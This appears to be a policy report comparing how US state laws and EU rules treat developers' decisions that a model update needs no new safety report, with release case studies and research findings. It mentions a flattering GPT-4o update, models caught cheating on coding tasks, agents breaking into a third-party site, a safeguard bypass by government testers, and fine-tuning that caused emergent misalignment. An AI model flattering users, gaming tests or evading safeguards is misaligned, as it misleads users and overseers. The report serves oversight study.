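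The Code should produce a record when a developer decides that no update is due. Under Measure 10.1, signatories must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request. A decision that a major update was immaterial should count as one. The AI Office would still need to know which decision to ask about. It could learn this from the outside evaluators whom signatories must allow to study their most capable released versions. A signatory's disclosure procedure cannot delay those evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when disclosing a finding would materially increase the risk.

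### Guidance since the Code was published

When the Code came out, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter asked the Commission to review it regularly, for example every two years, and to provide guidance on new developments between reviews. The signatories have since set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to help them apply the Code consistently.

According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the AI Office presented ways to use information about how people use a released model to assess its risks at the taskforce's meeting on 17 July 2026. This could help a developer notice that a model's uses have changed materially.

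The AI Office also addressed "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a developer relax its approach when competitors release potentially unsafe models. It said that developers should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. A developer could cite such a clause to argue that its justification still holds after a more capable update because a rival already offers something as dangerous. The AI Office's position makes that argument harder to use for routine updates, but it doesn't settle which changes are material.

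## Who checks the developer's judgement, and what happens if it is wrong?

Suppose a large developer trains its public chatbot further to make it better at programming. The product team decides the change is not material, so the company runs no new safety tests, publishes no report and releases the new version under the old name. The team is wrong, because the model has also become much better at breaking into computer networks. The consequences depend on how an authority would learn of the decision, what it could make the company hand over, and what measures it could impose.

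### California

No official in California reviews such decisions. Developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page lists only two kinds of report, one for critical safety incidents and one that periodically summarizes the risks from developers' own use of their models. A released update that has not yet harmed anyone would normally appear in neither. Some near misses would also be left out, because late amendments to SB 53 narrowed certain categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

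The Attorney General, who enforces the law, would therefore probably hear of the mistake from an outside researcher, a journalist or an employee. ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that SB 53 bars a developer from stopping a covered employee from disclosing information if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company is endangering public health or safety or has violated the law. This standard helps because "substantially modified" has no definition, and an employee needs only good reason to think that the model was substantially modified, even if that turns out to be wrong.

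SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer on the product team might not qualify, though section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees more generally when they report suspected violations of law to the government. The Legislature dropped contractors from SB 53's protections, which leaves out the outside specialists companies often hire to test their models. An employee who sues over retaliation under SB 53 can win only injunctions and attorneys' fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025).

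SB 53 gives the Attorney General no special power to inspect the model or order new tests, so an investigation would have to rely on general powers, such as subpoenas. A subpoena can only produce records that exist, and SB 53 does not expressly require a developer to record why it considered an update immaterial.

The penalty section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes*, offers three ways to bring a case over the update:

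| Possible violation | What the Attorney General would have to show | The developer's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing no transparency report | The model was substantially modified | The law doesn't define the phrase, and the company followed its own method |
| Failing to comply with its own framework | The framework required a step that the company skipped | The framework left the decision to the company's judgement |
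| Making a materially false or misleading statement | The company said something untrue, for example that its last risk assessment still applied | The statement was reasonable and made in good faith |

The good-faith exception covers only statements. If a court found that the model was substantially modified, a developer that honestly thought the update was minor would still have broken the law by not publishing a report. Its honesty might reduce the penalty, since the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

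The second route is probably the easiest to prove, but it works better against skipped procedures than against bad judgement. If a company promises in its framework that a safety committee will consider every update, it plainly fails to comply when the committee never meets, but it has done what it promised if the committee meets, looks at the wrong tests and approves the update.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue to recover it. The Legislature cut the maximum from $10 million in the same late amendments that added the good-faith exception. A $1 million penalty is 0.005 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. Even if a court treated the missing report, the breach of the framework and a misleading statement as three violations, the total would be at most $3 million. Delaying a release by a month to run more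 tests could easily cost more.

SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, but the law sets no civil penalty if they don't.

An earlier draft of the law would have made a wrong decision easier to find. Stanford Law School's *AI life cycle core principles framework scoring analysis* (2025), which scored the August 2025 version, lists a section on independent third-party audits and another on procedures for material modifications. The final law does not require audits, and a large developer only has to describe how it uses third parties to assess risk.

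The Department of Technology's yearly review won't help much either, because "substantially modified" is not among the definitions it covers.

### New York

New York will have a dedicated regulator, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which is part of the Department of Financial Services and will implement the RAISE Act from 1 January 2027. The office is still small. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported its first full-time appointment in September.

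DIGIT will receive registration statements, incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk. Under the act's text, published by the New York State Senate, it must also consider passing incident reports and summaries to the Attorney General. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, but a wrong decision about an update is not an incident until something happens. Until then, DIGIT would learn of the update only from the company's own announcement.

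The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that California's SB 53 has whistleblower protections, while New York's RAISE Act has a registration programme instead. Employees in New York would have to rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which protects people who report what they reasonably believe is illegal. Section 740 covers many independent contractors, so an outside tester may be better protected in New York than under SB 53.

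The state may also be able to find the mistake by running its own tests on the model. The new research centre at Binghamton University, which will help DIGIT review frameworks, will also test advanced AI systems independently. It will have more than 80 researchers and use the state's Empire AI computing facilities, according to SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026). If the researchers ran the same hacking tests on each public version of a model, they could notice a sudden improvement in its hacking ability, whether or not the developer thought it material. But the RAISE Act doesn't give the centre a right of access, so a company could limit it to what ordinary customers can use, with the safeguards switched on.

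#### Could DIGIT define "substantially modified"?

DIGIT could probably define the phrase by rule. The act authorises it to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed", which Davis Wright Tremaine reads as broad rulemaking authority. A duty that depends on an undefined phrase is an obvious subject for such a rule.

The law requires each large developer to explain how it determines when a model has been substantially modified. A developer could argue that the legislature thereby left the question to large developers, but this argument is fairly weak, because a company can choose how to apply a legal standard without choosing the standard itself. For example, a company chooses its own accounting software but does not decide what counts as income.

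DIGIT could also leave the phrase as it is and require a large developer to file a short quarterly list of the updates it released without a new report, with a reason for each. The act lets DIGIT consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, and one of its examples is sending frameworks to the office. A filing rule would be easier to write than a definition that suits every kind of update, and it would give the state specific decisions to investigate.

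DIGIT does not appear to have proposed either rule by early December 2026. Its guidance so far covers registration, incident reports and the schedule for internal-use summaries. From 2028, DIGIT must publish a yearly report, in which it can recommend changes to the act.

#### What New York can impose

New York's Attorney General can sue a large developer over the same three kinds of violation as in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, so a developer that wrongly failed to report on two updates could owe up to $4 million. The act gives private parties no right to sue over violations.

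DIGIT can impose penalties itself only for registration problems. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets them at $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, when a company doesn't file its disclosure statement or correct false information in it. DIGIT knows the most about the developers, but it can't fine one for a missing safety report and has to leave that to the Attorney General. The act doesn't let either of them order a company to retest a model or take it off the market, although the Attorney General could perhaps ask a court for such an order under more general laws against illegal business practices.

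Lawmakers have already proposed a stricter version, RAISE Act 2.0. According to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*, it would turn the same maximums into daily fines, require yearly outside audits and require a senior officer to certify a company's filings. It would also cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years. The auditors would need a state licence, and regulators would get more authority to examine how companies develop models, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

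Daily fines would give the developer more reason to report. If it released the hacking update without a report and the mistake came to light 180 days later, it could be fined up to $180 million for a first violation instead of $1 million. Certification might do less, because a company that decides no report is due may have no filing for the officer to sign.

### The European Union

The AI Office has more ways to learn about the update than either state. Signatories of the Code's safety chapter send it Model Reports and an outline of planned development. Under the AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a suspected systemic risk, and companies that build on a model can complain to it about the model's provider. It also runs a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

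Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to hand over its documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. The AI Office made its first binding information requests in August 2026, the month its enforcement powers took effect. For the hacking update, it could ask for the test results the team had when it decided and any record of the decision. A company that answers with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine for that alone.

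If the information is not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The Commission can demand access through the provider's online interface or by other technical means, including the source code. Neither state's law has a comparable power. It may be the most important power for dealing with a wrong decision about materiality, because officials could find out whether the model had become more dangerous instead of arguing about whether the company should have known.

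Article 93 then allows the Commission to ask the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" in which the provider can offer commitments.

Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can fine a provider only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently, so a company that assessed an update carefully but reached the wrong answer might not be fined. The Commission could still demand safeguards, though, and the company would risk a fine if it refused. The state laws are stricter, because taking care is no defence for failing to file a required report.

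#### What signing the Code changes

The Code is voluntary, so breaking it is not in itself an infringement. The Commission would have to show that the developer had breached the Act, for example the Article 55 duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. But a signatory that released the update without redoing its assessment would find it hard to argue that it had complied with the Act in another way, because it had chosen to comply by following the Code.

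A provider that has not signed the Code must show by other means that it meets the same duties. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a provider compare its measures with the Code's, and warns that it may receive more requests for information and access because the AI Office will know less about how it works. Signing may also reduce a company's fine, since the Commission can take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount.

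Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the rules on reassessment. Because Meta has not committed to the Code's trigger points or deadlines for updated reports, the AI Office would have to rely on the AI Act's general duty of continuous assessment for a Meta model. It would have the same powers to investigate, but would find it harder to prove that a new assessment was due on a particular day.

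The Act also gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. Under its guidelines, the Commission usually treats an updated version as the same model, so a developer could argue that a version released in late 2026 need not comply until August 2027 if the original model was on the market before the cutoff. The Commission would probably resist this argument for a heavily retrained model.

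### Outside auditors and the White House accord

Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028. Infobae describes them as audits of compliance, so an auditor should be able to check whether the developer followed its own procedure for judging updates. This is the closest any enacted American law comes to an outside check on unannounced decisions. But an update released just after one audit could be in use for about a year before the next, and if the procedure contains only a promise to use judgement, the auditor has little to check the company against.

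California has since enacted two laws on outside auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 began as a proposal to let the state approve private bodies to verify the safety of AI models, and AB 1405 as a proposal for a public register of AI auditors with rules about their independence. Both should make audits more trustworthy, but neither proposal originally required frontier developers to submit their decisions about updates to an auditor.

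Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which is voluntary and has no legal force. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026) describes the accord as covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor could ask to see decisions about immaterial updates, and the board committee could require management to submit them. The companies decide whether either happens, and an auditor who objected could not make a company run new tests.

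None of these measures singles out the materiality decision for review. An auditor might choose to examine it as part of a wider compliance check.

### Can federal law override the states?

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the California, New York or Illinois laws, and no court has struck them down. Executive Order 14365, the president's December 2025 order to federal agencies, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains.

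Federal pressure can weaken or stop state AI legislation even without a court ruling. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's broader AI law, and the state replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026, before a court decided the case. In Utah, a bill on frontier developers died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

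The Federal Trade Commission's proposed statement relies instead on a claimed conflict between laws like Colorado's and a federal regulatory scheme. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, Broadband Breakfast reported.

Congress could settle the matter, but it seems unlikely to override the state laws soon. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, and what Congress will do about AI is still unclear, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, which would cover developers of models above 10^26 operations, will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

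Representative Trahan's plan to let more protective state laws survive would be hard to apply to modified models. Suppose Congress required a new report whenever later training used more than a tenth of the original compute, while state laws still left substantial modification undefined. The federal rule would be easier to enforce, but the state rule could cover an update that removed a model's refusals using little compute. A court would have to decide which rule was more protective, and the answer might differ from one update to the next.

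Under the bill's original ban on new state obligations, a developer could also argue that a DIGIT rule defining "substantially modified" was a new obligation, even if the RAISE Act itself survived. DIGIT therefore has some reason to write any such rule before Congress acts.

### Who decides under each regime

Voluntary frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, still exist alongside the legal ones. Even there, both state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. The table covers a large developer that updates its own model.

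| Regime | Who writes the criterion? | Who applies it? | Who sees the reasoning behind a "not material" decision? | Who can overrule the developer, and when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely voluntary framework | The developer | The developer | Company staff, and outsiders only if the company chooses | The company's own leadership or board, at any time |
| California, SB 53 | The Legislature wrote the undefined phrase; the developer writes the method | The developer | The Attorney General, if an investigation finds records | A court, after release, in a case that only the Attorney General can bring; up to $1 million per violation |
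| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | As in California, but DIGIT could probably add a definition | The developer | The Attorney General, as in California; DIGIT too, if it requires new filings | A court, after release, in a case brought by the Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| EU, signatory of the Code's safety chapter | The Code sets the general test; the developer writes its risk tiers and the conditions that would defeat its justification | The developer | The AI Office, on request | The Commission, usually after release; it can evaluate, restrict or withdraw the model and fine up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, and the EU's Court of Justice can review its fines |
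| EU, provider that has not signed | The Act sets a general duty of risk assessment, with no specific test for updates | The developer | The AI Office, on request | The Commission, with the same powers |

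## How were these rules applied to model releases in 2025 and 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish enough about their releases for outsiders to see how they have treated updated models. Eight releases between April 2025 and September 2026 give a fair range of cases. California's SB 53 covers only the last five.

### GPT-4.1: no system card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 and said that it beat some of its existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming. A spokesperson said that the model "is not a frontier model" and would therefore get no system card of its own, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). OpenAI also argued that GPT-4.1 "doesn't introduce new modalities or ways of interacting with the model", as *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* reported. (A modality is a type of input or output,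 such as text or images.)

When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, no law required a safety report, so only OpenAI's own framework applied. This was presumably the older version, because the new one is dated 15 April and OpenAI called o3 and o4-mini its first launch under it. CyberScoop, however, described GPT-4.1 as the first model since OpenAI announced changes to its safety testing. The older framework's trigger for a new assessment was a doubling of effective compute. The reasons OpenAI gave reporters for not publishing a report concerned novelty, not compute, and they don't establish whether it had tested GPT-4.1 for severe risks.

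Some safety results came out later. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reported that GPT-4.1 scored 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to attempts to trick a model into harmful answers. That was behind GPT-4o-mini and o3, though GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 on human-written attack prompts. CyberScoop reported that SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, found GPT-4.1 three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse. SplxAI has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, and ordinary misuse is not the same as severe risk. Still, without a system card, readers had no OpenAI results at launch to compare with SplxAI's.

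### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Ten days after releasing GPT-4.1, OpenAI began sending ChatGPT users an update to GPT-4o, which they had been using since May 2024. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update combined several training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI initially thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

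Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual ability and safety tests and tried the new version with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. None of its pre-release tests measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

OpenAI's framework would almost certainly not have required a new assessment, because flattery is unrelated to the three areas of severe risk the framework covers. The update could still do harm. OpenAI acknowledged concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, and said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

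OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. It said it described its safety testing in system cards only for "big new launches". Afterwards, it promised to explain the known limitations of incremental updates to ChatGPT and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release. It made these promises in a blog post, and SB 53's duty to follow a published framework doesn't extend to promises made elsewhere.

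Repairing the model also meant changing it after release. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Requiring a full assessment before each change would have left people using the flattering version for much longer.

### Claude Opus 4.1: below the threshold, but tested

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 as an update to Claude Opus 4 from May. It is the only one of the three 2025 releases for which the developer publicly compared the update with its own trigger.

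Anthropic explained in its *System Card Addendum* (2025) that it had to run a comprehensive assessment only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. The two criteria were still fourfold growth in effective compute and six months of accumulated improvements. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.1 met neither, and so under its policy "no further testing is necessary".

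Anthropic tested Opus 4.1 anyway and called the tests voluntary. That is only partly right, because the first criterion refers to results on automated tests in risky subjects, and Anthropic could hardly know that the model fell short of it without running some of them. Anthropic also gave no estimate of the growth in effective compute. It argued instead that the test scores were consistent with a model below the threshold.

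| Test | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges solved at least once in 30 attempts | 16 of 35 | 18 of 35 |
| Hard programming problems solved, on average | 16.6 of 42 | 18.4 of 42 |
| Creative biology questions (score) | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Harmful requests handled safely | 97.27% | 98.76% |
| Coding tasks on which a monitor caught the model cheating | 9% | 12% |

The scores support Anthropic's conclusion. The gains are small, and Opus 4.1 did slightly worse than Opus 4 on several AI research tasks. But the tests were narrower than those for a new model. Anthropic used only automated tests, with no trials involving volunteers and no sessions in which experts tried to get dangerous help. It also ran no new tests with government partners before release, reasoning that their work on Opus 4 was still relevant. It published the 22-page addendum on 5 August.

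The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply three days before Opus 4.1 was released. They probably made little difference to the release, because Opus 4.1 would count as the same model as Opus 4 and could benefit from the extra time given to models already on the market.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the first complaint under SB 53

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It combined the programming ability of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning of GPT-5.2. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the company's first model to reach "high" in cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI was more cautious in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published the same day, writing that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but was treating it as High because it could not rule this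 out.

That judgement rested on three tests of hacking ability. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's threshold on all of them.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | About the same | About the same |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Multi-step attacks on a simulated network | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

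For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI also relied partly on tests done with earlier models. Outside testers spent 3,526 hours trying to get past a program that screens requests and answers for dangerous hacking content, first using a version of GPT-5.2 and then GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI wrote that the newer model could change some of the results, "but likely not significantly". The UK's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards with early access to GPT-5.3-Codex itself. In about 10 hours, it developed a way around them that worked on many different requests.

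The complaint came from the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. It claimed that, once a model reached High in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework also required safeguards against misalignment, such as the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. It did not dispute that OpenAI had recognised a material change. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so releasing the model without the required safeguards would violate California law, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

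OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. In the system card, it had already called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and written that it meant to require the safeguards only when High hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

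If the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI's own account makes its position difficult. OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged in the card that this would not be adequate for the safeguards report its framework requires. Its defence therefore depends mostly on its interpretation of the framework. A court would probably give more weight to the published text than to what OpenAI meant by it, because developers publish frameworks to tell outsiders what they have promised.

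Even on OpenAI's reading, the model has to lack long-range autonomy, and the company admitted that it had no robust test for this. It relied on substitute measures and on the judgement of its experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The evidence in the card is mixed:

- OpenAI wrote that the results on the simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, saw the model continue to make progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of analysis.
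- Irregular, a security company, found that it solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out attacks in several stages.

The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release. OpenAI promised clearer wording in a later version of the framework. SB 53's 30-day deadline would apply to a material change to the framework but not to a clarification, so how OpenAI describes the note also affects its duties.

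California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, Nolan reported. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, some experts again questioned whether the company had properly implemented the same safeguards, Fortune reported. Critics were able to make the February complaint because OpenAI had published a system card they could compare with its framework, which it had not done for GPT-4.1.

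### Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5: upgrades behind the frontier

Two of Anthropic's 2026 upgrades probably needed no separate risk analysis under the company's current "significantly more capable" trigger, but it published a system card for each.

Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. But it also reported that, without safeguards, Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most of the company's hacking tests. A customer who switched from the older Opus model would therefore get a model that was better at hacking, unless the safeguards prevented it.

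Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and judged it no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it then offered to the general public. By September, Anthropic was calling Opus 5 its "previous frontier" on an index that combines many benchmarks. Opus 5 scored 160.73 on that index, against 159.46 for Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5. The difference is well within the margin of error, so the two statements don't contradict each other. But they suggest that "more capable" can depend on which measure a company chooses, at least when two models are this close.

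SB 53 applied to both releases, but each had a system card, so Anthropic did not need to decide whether either model was "substantially modified".

### The GPT-5.6 update of August 2026

OpenAI handled an update to its GPT-5.6 models in ChatGPT very differently from the GPT-4o update of 2025. It published a short report, *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, which builds on the longer *GPT-5.6 System Card*. OpenAI concluded that neither updated model reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement, and it kept the safeguards from the original release.

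The report also describes new testing. OpenAI measured the models' capabilities at maximum reasoning effort, to find their upper limit, and ran its safety tests at the lowest settings, which most people use. For the first time, it also included tests for users under 18. These tests have little to do with the severe risks in OpenAI's framework, but they are closer to the kind of harm at issue in the GPT-4o update.

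The update fell under both SB 53 and the EU's rules. A short report like this one could also serve as California's transparency report if it contained everything the state requires.

### Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1: one model, two levels of safeguards

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released one new model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has safeguards that block high-risk requests in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has the same weights but looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the same way.

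Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. The company tested Mythos 5.1 to find out what the model could do and Fable 5.1 to find out what ordinary users would experience. This is a sensible way to assess both, because the results for Mythos 5.1, the less protected version, still apply if Fable 5.1's safeguards fail. Those results also cover some later changes. Anthropic planned to start relaxing the cybersecurity safeguards for vetted users "in the near future" after the release, and it had already measured the model's hacking ability without them.

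Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most capable model, but its improvement over Mythos 5 was uneven. It scored 161.98 on the combined index, about 2.5 points above Mythos 5, and the margins of error overlap. Biology experts who had tried both models rated the new one as equal or slightly less helpful for weapons work, while it matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across Anthropic's own hacking tests. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, an outside commentary, gave a stronger assessment than the index, calling Fable 5.1 the most capable public model "by a healthy margin".

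METR tested the model before release and thought it likely to be more capable than current public models. It found a gain in some AI research skills that was consistent with an above-trend increase, but suspected the gain was not enough to fully automate such research. METR had 10 business days of access, half the minimum described as appropriate for most evaluations in the EU Code's guidance, though its work was only one part of the testing. It said it was not checking whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies.

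Anthropic could probably have argued that Mythos 5.1 was not "significantly more capable" than Mythos 5. It analysed the risks anyway, because it now publishes a system card with each model release and uses it to explain whether the model changes the conclusions of the latest Risk Report. It may leave out slower work, such as trials with volunteers, for models that don't advance the frontier. In practice, a judgement about capability now affects how thoroughly Anthropic tests a model more than whether it publishes a report.

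The card contains two other changes that a capability trigger would have missed:

- **A looser safeguard.** Fable 5.1 lets all users search source code for security flaws. Anthropic disclosed this with the release, when its policy would have let it wait for a later Risk Report.
- **A higher estimate of risk.** Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It had already explained this in its August Risk Report, and the reason was recent incidents in which its models misbehaved during hacking tests. New information about existing models had changed the assessment.

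SB 53 and the EU's rules both applied, and Anthropic said its Frontier Compliance Framework sets out how it meets SB 53 and the EU Code. California required a report in any case because this was a new model.

### How often did an incremental release come with a report?

For this count, an incremental release is an updated version or a successor in an existing line of models. GPT-5.3-Codex and the two Claude 5.1 products are the most doubtful entries because their developers presented them as advances.

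| Release | Date | Developer's view of the change | Published with the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Not a frontier model | No safety report |
| GPT-4o update | April 2025 | "Fairly subtle" | Release notes only |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | Below both of Anthropic's criteria | Short addendum |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | First to be treated as High in cybersecurity | Full system card |
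| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 | No advance on Anthropic's best model | Full system card |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | No more capable overall than Fable 5 | Full system card |
| GPT-5.6 update | August 2026 | Existing safeguards still suitable | Short report |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Anthropic's most capable model | Full system card |

Four of the eight releases came with a full system card, two with a shorter document and two with no safety report. The two without one came out in 2025. All five releases in the SB 53 period had a safety report.

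The difference between the two years could be due to chance. If the two releases without a report had been scattered at random among the eight, both would have fallen in 2025 about 11 percent of the time, or 20 percent if the two doubtful entries are left out. A developer that published no report for a third of its updates would still have a 13 percent chance of showing a report for each of five updates picked at random.

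The eight releases are also not a random sample. GPT-4.1 and the GPT-4o update are well known because people complained about them, which makes 2025 look worse. Most of the 2026 releases are easy to find because the developer published a document about them. The table would miss any update that OpenAI or Anthropic made in 2026 without telling anyone, and those updates matter most for this question. It also has no releases from Google, Meta or xAI.

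Anthropic published a report of some kind with all four of its releases, before and after SB 53 took effect. The change therefore came entirely from OpenAI, which published no reports for two releases and then reports for both of the next two. OpenAI also published a system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, another programming model, in November 2025, after Governor Newsom signed SB 53 but before it took effect. Including that release would raise the 2025 count from one report for three releases to two for four.

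The law could have caused OpenAI's change, but so could criticism of its 2025 releases, the EU Code or the growing abilities of its models. Eight cases aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. They do show that a developer may publish a report even when its own policy doesn't call for new testing, since Anthropic reported on Opus 4.1 after concluding that its policy required no further testing.

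## Do compute and benchmark thresholds catch the updates that change risk?

In 2025, Anthropic concluded from modest test scores that Claude Opus 4.1 was below its compute threshold and needed no further testing. That reasoning assumes that a little extra training, or a small gain on a test, means a small change in risk. The assumption was probably right for Opus 4.1, but researchers have since found clear exceptions. Some short training runs changed a model's behavior far outside the subject of the training, and some models became much more capable without any extra training.

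### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on computer code with security flaws. The models learned to write flawed code, but they also began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling people to electrocute themselves, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and one open model, and did not appear when the training code was secure or had an educational purpose.

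The first measurements probably overstated the rate of misaligned answers. Betley's team chose its eight main test questions after seeing the results, and on 48 questions it had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent instead of 20 percent. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) therefore ran a larger test on GPT-4o and 12 open models, with 240 prompts and more than a million responses. Each open model was trained on 5,400 coding examples, twice with different random seeds, and compared with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Only two of the 12 open models became misaligned with both seeds, and three more with one.

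Two of their results are a problem for any compute threshold. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 percent of the coding task by step 8 of a 40-step run and was still as well behaved as its twin, but it became misaligned in the remaining steps. No practical threshold could separate the step-8 model from the final one. The researchers also retrained GPT-4o with a much lower learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. The model kept 97.7 percent of its performance on the task and lost about three quarters of the misalignment, presumably with about the same computation.

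The training data mattered more than the size of the run. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned on their test, although that test overlaps with medical safety. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets that can cause such misalignment. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and left out questions about the training topic. The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, where 0 is no change and 1 is the worst possible result.

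Six of the eight models stayed within two percentage points of their original scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. One of the six, Llama-3.3-70B, had the second-largest shift in behaviour, at 0.306, which a developer looking only for a jump in capability would have missed.

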